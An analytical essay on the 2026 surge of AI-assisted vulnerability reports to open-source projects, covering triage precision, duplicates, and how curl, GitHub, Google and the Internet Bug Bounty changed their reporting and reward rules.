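Trail of Bits publishes similar counts for Patch the Planet, its initiative to find and fix bugs in open-source software. By late October 2026, it listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were awaiting acceptance. The remaining 1,357 were listed as "reported + confirmed".

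These three groups add up to all 2,036 reports, including those closed during triage, which have no separate category. Some of the 1,357 may therefore be rejected reports, so the figures can't be used to calculate precision.

Projects had merged fixes for 23% of Trail of Bits' reports, compared with known patches for 12% of those in Anthropic's scan. Nearly all the entries on the published list link to a proposed fix, which probably helps. But the two programs cover different software and periods, and Trail of Bits counts a fix when a project merges it, while Anthropic's main description requires a released fix.

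Averages also hide how unevenly the work arrives. Patch the Planet's busiest day was June 2, with 224 entries. At two hours each, those entries would have taken about 450 hours to triage, or nearly three months of full-time work for one person.

### Duplicates

A report can be correct but describe a flaw the maintainers already know about. If precision counts these duplicates as valid, it hides their cost. For example, if 90 of 100 reports are valid but describe only 30 different flaws, precision is 90%. At $150 per report, the formula gives a triage cost of $167 per valid report, but the cost per distinct flaw is $500.

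The cost per distinct flaw depends on how quickly someone recognizes a duplicate. If the 60 duplicates take 15 minutes each instead of two hours, that cost falls to about $238.

According to Help Net Security, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote in May 2026 that AI reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. GamingOnLinux (2026) adds that people on the list were spending their time forwarding reports and replying that a bug had already been fixed. Torvalds gave no counts, so the share of duplicates is unknown.

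The Linux kernel security team's guidance, *Security bugs*, warns that several researchers using AI tend to find the same flaw at once, often on the same day. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen identical flaws arrive several days in a row.

Duplicate reports can also arrive months apart. AISLE reported an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL on January 6, 2026, and wrote the fix that the project used. An Anthropic researcher independently reported the same flaw on March 10, 63 days later. A finder with a long backlog is especially likely to send late duplicates. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

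A single finder can also report the same bug more than once. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. Patch the Planet's list for Scapy, a Python tool for analyzing network traffic, has at least four entries about PostgreSQL database traffic ending a capture early. Judging by their titles, they may well describe the same flaw.

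A duplicate report carries some information, because an attacker could also find a flaw that two researchers found with ordinary tools. VulnCheck raised this concern about Anthropic's unreviewed candidates in June. A second report may therefore be a good reason to fix a flaw sooner, but a tenth adds more triage work and little new information.

### Is precision still the limit?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is now the capacity to validate and repair flaws, particularly the time of open-source maintainers, rather than the ability to find them. They divide the cost of a fixed vulnerability into five parts: generating candidates, validating them, establishing their impact, preparing a fix, and having the maintainers review and release it. AI has made the first part cheap.

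Pesoli and colleagues' best example is a two-week search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. The model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities. That is a precision of 20%, or about five reports per vulnerability. Assuming each report takes half an hour to two hours to validate, at $100 to $250 an hour, Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validation would cost $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. They stress that these are not measured costs.

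If all 112 reports in the example had been valid, however, validation would have cost only $50 to $500 per vulnerability. Much of the scarcity that Pesoli and colleagues describe results from low precision, because reviewers spend most of their time on invalid reports.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that anyone can now run a model to find potential flaws, and that the bottleneck is assessing which ones are real. He finds about the same ratio of signal to noise in a project's security inbox as in a model's raw output. Outsiders can't help much with triage unless the maintainers already trust them. Until maintainers learn that a stranger's reports are 95% accurate, they have to check them as much as reports from someone who is mostly wrong.

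Whether triage or repair is the bigger constraint depends on how many hours each takes per valid finding. If judging a report takes h hours and precision, the fraction of reports that are valid, is p, then each valid finding takes h/p hours of triage. If fixing it takes f hours, triage takes longer than repair when p is below h/f. With two hours to judge a report and eight to fix a flaw, that threshold is 25%. At 11% precision, each valid finding would need about 18 hours of triage and 8 of repair. At 74%, triage would fall to less than 3 hours.

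OpenSSL's reports probably have low enough precision that triage takes more time than repair. The project handles more than nine reports for every CVE, so repair would take more time only if fixing a vulnerability took over nine times as long as judging a report. The same is probably true of curl, since Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Both projects also fix ordinary bugs that people report as vulnerabilities, which makes the comparison less clear-cut.

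In Anthropic's scan, by contrast, outside firms accept 94% of the findings they review, yet thousands of valid findings have not reached a maintainer, and most of those reported have no known patch. Higher precision would do little to reduce that backlog.

Repair can move faster when the finder also owns the code. A single Firefox release included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla already had systems for removing duplicates, testing patches and shipping them. Anthropic also reports that companies used Claude to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, and it attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own software. Outside finders don't have that advantage with a volunteer project, but they can do more of the work before they send a report. Pesoli and colleagues want them to pay for validation, supply a tested fix, and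 measure success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Neither Anthropic nor Trail of Bits publishes how many hours maintainers spend.

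## How projects and bounty programs changed their rules

Triage rarely takes the reporter's own time or money, so a report can be worth sending even if it is probably wrong. During 2026, several open-source projects and bounty programs changed their rules to discourage such reports or to protect the people who check them.

### The reporter's calculation

For someone who hopes to earn money from a report, the average gain is:

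expected gain = chance of acceptance × reward − cost of producing the report

curl used to pay $500 for a vulnerability of low severity. At a 1 in 25 chance of acceptance, about what Stenberg estimated for early 2026, a report is worth $20 before costs. If an AI can produce it for a dollar, it makes sense to send it. The maintainers, however, need about $150 worth of time to check it, assuming two hours at $75 an hour. With 25 such reports, the reporter spends $25 and can expect $500, while the maintainers work 50 hours to find one minor flaw.

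The work of writing a report used to discourage weak submissions. If a report takes a day of work worth $400, a $500 reward covers the cost only if the chance of acceptance is at least 80%. If the report costs $1 to produce, a 1 in 500 chance is enough. High maximum rewards also encourage reports that are unlikely to succeed, since even a 1 in 500 chance of curl's old maximum of $10,000 is worth $20 on average.

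The table shows how different rules would affect two hypothetical reporters. The speculative reporter spends $1 on each report and is right one time in 25. The careful reporter spends $100 on each report, including the cost of making a working proof of concept, and is right nine times in ten.

| Rule | Speculative reporter's gain per report | Careful reporter's gain per report |
|---|---:|---:|
| $500 reward | $19 | $350 |
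| Reward cut to $250 | $9 | $125 |
| No reward | −$1 | −$100 |
| $500 reward, $25 fee for every report | −$6 | $325 |
| $500 reward, $25 penalty for every rejected report | −$5 | $348 |
| $500 reward, proof of concept required (an extra $30 of work for the speculative reporter) | −$11 | $350 |

The fee, the penalty and the proof requirement turn the speculative reporter's gain into a loss but cost the careful reporter little or nothing. Ending the reward stops both reporters from making money, but the speculative one then loses only a dollar per report, so a small chance of public credit may be reason enough to continue.

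Many reporters probably don't weigh the risk of a penalty before they submit. In the FOSDEM talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said that many people genuinely believe ChatGPT will find a security problem if they ask for one, and that they should report it. A penalty discourages these people only once they realize how often they are wrong.

### Removing the reward

curl's bounty ran from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg writes that it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, or at least $1,150 per vulnerability. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded program on HackerOne, so curl ended the payments to save time and energy rather than money. The project's new policy, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, states that a bounty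 gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. curl also stopped helping researchers obtain rewards from anyone else.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but the figures he got from HackerOne don't fit this very well. Over the previous year, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid for them, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. He left open why curl was worse off.

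The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026, so curl's payments would probably have ended soon anyway. HackerOne (2026) gave a different reason from curl's. It was concerned that AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. The program gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, which made less sense once finding flaws became easier than fixing them. Invented reports could never earn a reward, because the program had always required maintainers to confirm, fix and publish a vulnerability before its finder could claim one, but maintainers still had to read them.

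The pause also ended payments at projects that hadn't asked for it. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, had taken part in the program since 2016. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project paused its own bounty because it had no other source of money. TYPO3 (2026), which makes software for managing websites, ended its public bounty after using up the year's budget. Its security team also complained of too many reports, including duplicates and a growing number written with AI, but didn't describe them as mostly false.

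Google tried stricter rules before it stopped taking reports. Under its 2025 rules, Google's program for open-source software paid $101 to $7,500 for flaws in the company's products. In March 2026, Google complained of AI-generated reports that contained hallucinations or described bugs with little effect on security. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) opens by saying that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quotes, Google only asks for better proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz.

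On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The pause does not affect reports sent before that date, and researchers can still report supply-chain flaws, such as ways to tamper with the code that Google distributes. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no end date for the pause, although some news reports did.

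### Raising the cost of a report

curl had tried several other measures before it ended the payments. It added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. An honest answer could only hurt the reporter, and the maintainers had no reliable way to check a dishonest one. Bans did little because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming reporters helped somewhat but didn't stop the reports.

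GitHub kept its bounty program for flaws in its own platform but raised its standards for reports. In May 2026, it announced that a complete report must include a working proof of concept that demonstrates real harm. A report is incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" something but does not show it. Researchers may use AI but must check its output before submitting.

A proof requirement works well against invented reports because nobody can demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. But someone still has to run the proof, since a reporter can fake its output, as in the HTTP/3 report to curl. Honest reporters can also meet the requirement more easily than before. Stenberg notes that producing a proof of concept, once a difficult part of a reporter's work, now takes "a prompt or two".

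Proofs are less useful against reports that are accurate but don't describe a vulnerability. GitHub's example is a repository whose scripts run when someone checks out the code. A researcher can easily demonstrate this, but the software is meant to work this way, and GitHub expects users to decide which code they trust. It therefore publishes a list of findings that don't qualify. Anyone who reports one of them risks a lower Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports.

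In July, GitHub (2026) tied access and pay to a researcher's record. Newcomers can submit up to four reports before they must meet a minimum Signal score. The public program now pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Researchers who have found one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low ones can join a private program, where GitHub pays $1,000 to more than $30,000 and promises faster responses.

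A speculative reporter with a 1 in 25 chance per report can expect $40 in total from four attempts at a $250 reward, and has only a 15% chance of submitting at least one valid report. The limit therefore works if new accounts are hard to create, but curl's experience with bans suggests that this is a weak point. curl was already on HackerOne when its problems began, and Stenberg found the platform's reputation system and settings insufficient.

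People have often suggested charging reporters a fee. A commenter on Brockmeier's article proposed that reporters pay $10 and receive $20 if the bug is real, so they would profit only if they were right more than half the time. Stenberg decided against fees in January. International payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real bugs. A $25 charge is trivial for a security company but may not be for a student in a poor country.

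The price of AI also affects the calculation, though projects can't control it. In April 2026, curl went several days without a report, and in his *Daniel's week* email of April 24, Stenberg wondered whether there was some truth in the jokes that higher AI prices were the reason. A few quiet days are very weak evidence, and the reports soon resumed.

### Closing the inbox for a month

Making false reports less profitable does little to reduce the work when most reports are accurate. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *26th May 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing that his wife had, for the first time in his life, voiced concerns about his working hours.

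curl's maintainers decided to accept no vulnerability reports in July. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced on June 15 that the HackerOne form would close on July 1 and reopen on August 3, and that the team would ignore reports sent by email. Only customers with paid support contracts would get help. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for reports that had piled up.

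A commenter in the forum thread *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026) objected that announcing the pause let attackers know exactly when curl would go unpatched. The CVE Program told curl that the program's rules require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. The project went ahead with the pause, reasoning that the organization above it in the program could assign a CVE number in an emergency.

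In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the month-long closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He received one report by email and ignored it. The maintainers rested, reviewed proposed features and improved the documentation. Nobody needed an emergency CVE number, and no worried company bought a support contract to get around the closure.

He could not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but the risk was real. The maintainers took only hours to confirm the serious use-after-free that Luna Tong reported in September, but the report would have waited a month if it had arrived on July 2.

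The closure didn't reduce the number of reports in the long run either. Anyone who found a flaw in July could send it in August, and Stenberg expected more duplicates than usual because several people might have found the same flaw during the closure. Over one weekend in October and the days that followed, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to the *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026.

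### Handling minor flaws in public

The October reports led to a more lasting change. Since October 26, curl has handled LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, a policy Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). This makes most of the work public, because over 90% of recent submissions were below HIGH and the team could tell this quickly.

Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains the procedure:

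1. A maintainer labels each new report that might concern security as "ASSESS", and anyone can comment on it.
2. The maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability. They relabel it LOW or MEDIUM if it is, and NONE if it is an ordinary bug. Anyone with a convincing argument can get them to reconsider.
3. They merge a fix as soon as it works.
4. They draft the security advisory in public too, but send the details to the CVE database only when they release a version with the fix.

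Stenberg acknowledges that each report takes as much work as before. He hopes more people will share the work, for example by checking fixes. Researchers were already using AI to look for similar flaws and for mistakes in the fixes whenever curl announced new vulnerabilities. If they can see a fix earlier, they may find its mistakes before the release. A public list should also reduce duplicates, since finders can check whether someone has already reported a flaw.

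The main drawback is that attackers can read the reports too. curl normally publishes a release about every eight weeks, so a flaw reported just after one release could be public for most of the eight weeks before users get a fixed version. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. The policy excludes the most serious flaws for this reason.

Someone could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and file it publicly. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem. When AI severity ratings are wrong, they are usually too high as well.

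The curl team considered ignoring minor vulnerabilities altogether, which would save more time, but decided it wouldn't work because a reporter can appeal through the CVE Program and another organization can then assign a CVE number. Instead, the team has become stricter about what counts as a LOW severity vulnerability.

It is too early to say how much the public will help. The first large test was the batch of 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which Stenberg posted over several days to avoid overwhelming the team. The maintainers still did most of the assessment, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed when he described the results later in November.

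### Whether ending the payments worked

Invented reports became rare at curl soon after the payments stopped, but other things changed at the same time. In February, the first month without rewards, curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It received only eight reports that month, one of which described a confirmed vulnerability. According to the *Daniel's week* email of February 27, 2026, new reports arrived as soon as curl switched back to HackerOne, as if people had been waiting for the inbox to reopen. By April, curl was receiving about eight reports a week, still without rewards. The February drop was therefore probably due more to the move to GitHub than to the end of payments.

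When someone asked on social media why the reports had suddenly become better in March, Stenberg, writing as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't strictly true, since curl had ended its payments only a month earlier, but the similar improvement at other projects supports his view that the tooling was responsible.

Projects can also attract many bad reports without offering money. An audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk described a 600% increase at a project that had never had a bounty. In the HackerOne figures, some projects that did pay saw no increase during 2025.

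Google's experience is the best evidence that rewards still affect the quality of reports, but it is suggestive at most. Google's reporters had access to the same improved tools as curl's, yet Google found the vast majority of automated submissions invalid in October 2026, while most of curl's reports that year identified a real flaw. One possible explanation is that money attracts people who don't check what the AI produces. But Google's program covered many projects, and the company didn't say how many of the invalid reports were invented and how many described real but harmless bugs.

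There is stronger evidence that ending the payments did little to reduce the number of valid reports. curl confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the bounty in almost seven years, and 81 in the first 11 months of 2026, nearly all without payment. Many of those 81 came from companies such as AISLE, for which a CVE credit is good advertising. Smaller projects that offer less publicity might lose more valid reports without a bounty.

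### Good reports that stricter rules delay or exclude

Researchers with a good record also suffer when a program is overloaded. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security in May that organizations were taking much longer to review legitimate reports and act on them. He had contributed to some programs for a decade and couldn't see himself continuing while they treated him like someone with no credibility. If people like Shah leave, the share of reports that are valid falls further, because their reports are valid more often than the average reporter's.

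GitHub's private program, announced two months later, addresses this complaint by giving proven researchers faster responses. But a newcomer with an important discovery starts in the slower queue, with lower pay and only four attempts.

Proof requirements also exclude some real flaws, such as those that MDASH found but couldn't prove and those in DeepBinary that crashed Windows in only some runs. A reporter who understands such a flaw but can't trigger it reliably may have to drop it, and a program that rejects incomplete reports can't measure how many of them were right. Programs could waive the requirement for researchers with a good record, since their unproven claims are more likely to be true.

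Stenberg said at FOSDEM that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to submit any report, good or bad. Each project has to decide how many good reports it is willing to lose. A company with a paid security team can set a lower bar for reports and read more of them. A volunteer project with a full queue may lose good reports whatever it does, because nobody has time to read them.

### Reports that arrive with a tested fix

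Some maintainers want reporters to do more than prove that a flaw exists. Linus Torvalds asked people who find kernel bugs with AI to "create a patch too", because someone else has probably found the same bug. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a short introduction written by a human, a program that reproduces the problem and a proposed patch. He writes that even a patch that is only 80% right helps, because it shows the team what the problem is.

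Unlike a written report, a fix can also be tested automatically. When someone proposes a change to curl, about 200 automated jobs build and test it, and the maintainers needn't look at it until it passes. Programs can pay for fixes instead of reports, as Google does in its Patch Rewards Program, to which it now directs researchers.

But AI-written fixes are often wrong. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a study in which 1Password's security researchers had AI find and repair flaws. Of the patches, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and another 20.1% closed it but changed how the application behaved. Only 26% were clean. The results improved considerably when the AI had proper background information.

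Suppose a patch takes one hour to review and four hours to write. If 26% of patches are usable and the rest are worthless, each review saves an average of 1.04 hours of writing, or almost nothing after subtracting the review time. At 75%, each review would save three hours of writing, or two hours net. The benefit therefore depends on how well the sender has tested the fix.

At a minimum, the sender should run the proof of concept against the patched version, then run the project's own tests. These checks would catch many bad patches, but a single proof of concept tests only one way to exploit the flaw. The most common failure in 1Password's study was a patch that left another way open. People can make the same mistake, as Heelan did in his first fix for the Kerberos flaw in ksmbd. A maintainer still has to understand the flaw well enough to judge whether the patch covers all of it.

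curl's experience with proposed fixes is mixed. Some of the patches that came with the OSS Scanner findings were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Proposed changes of all kinds have also become a burden. In January, Stenberg wrote that AI-written changes weren't a problem for curl because the automated tests filtered out the bad ones. By October, their number was rising steeply, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand the code their AI had written. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.
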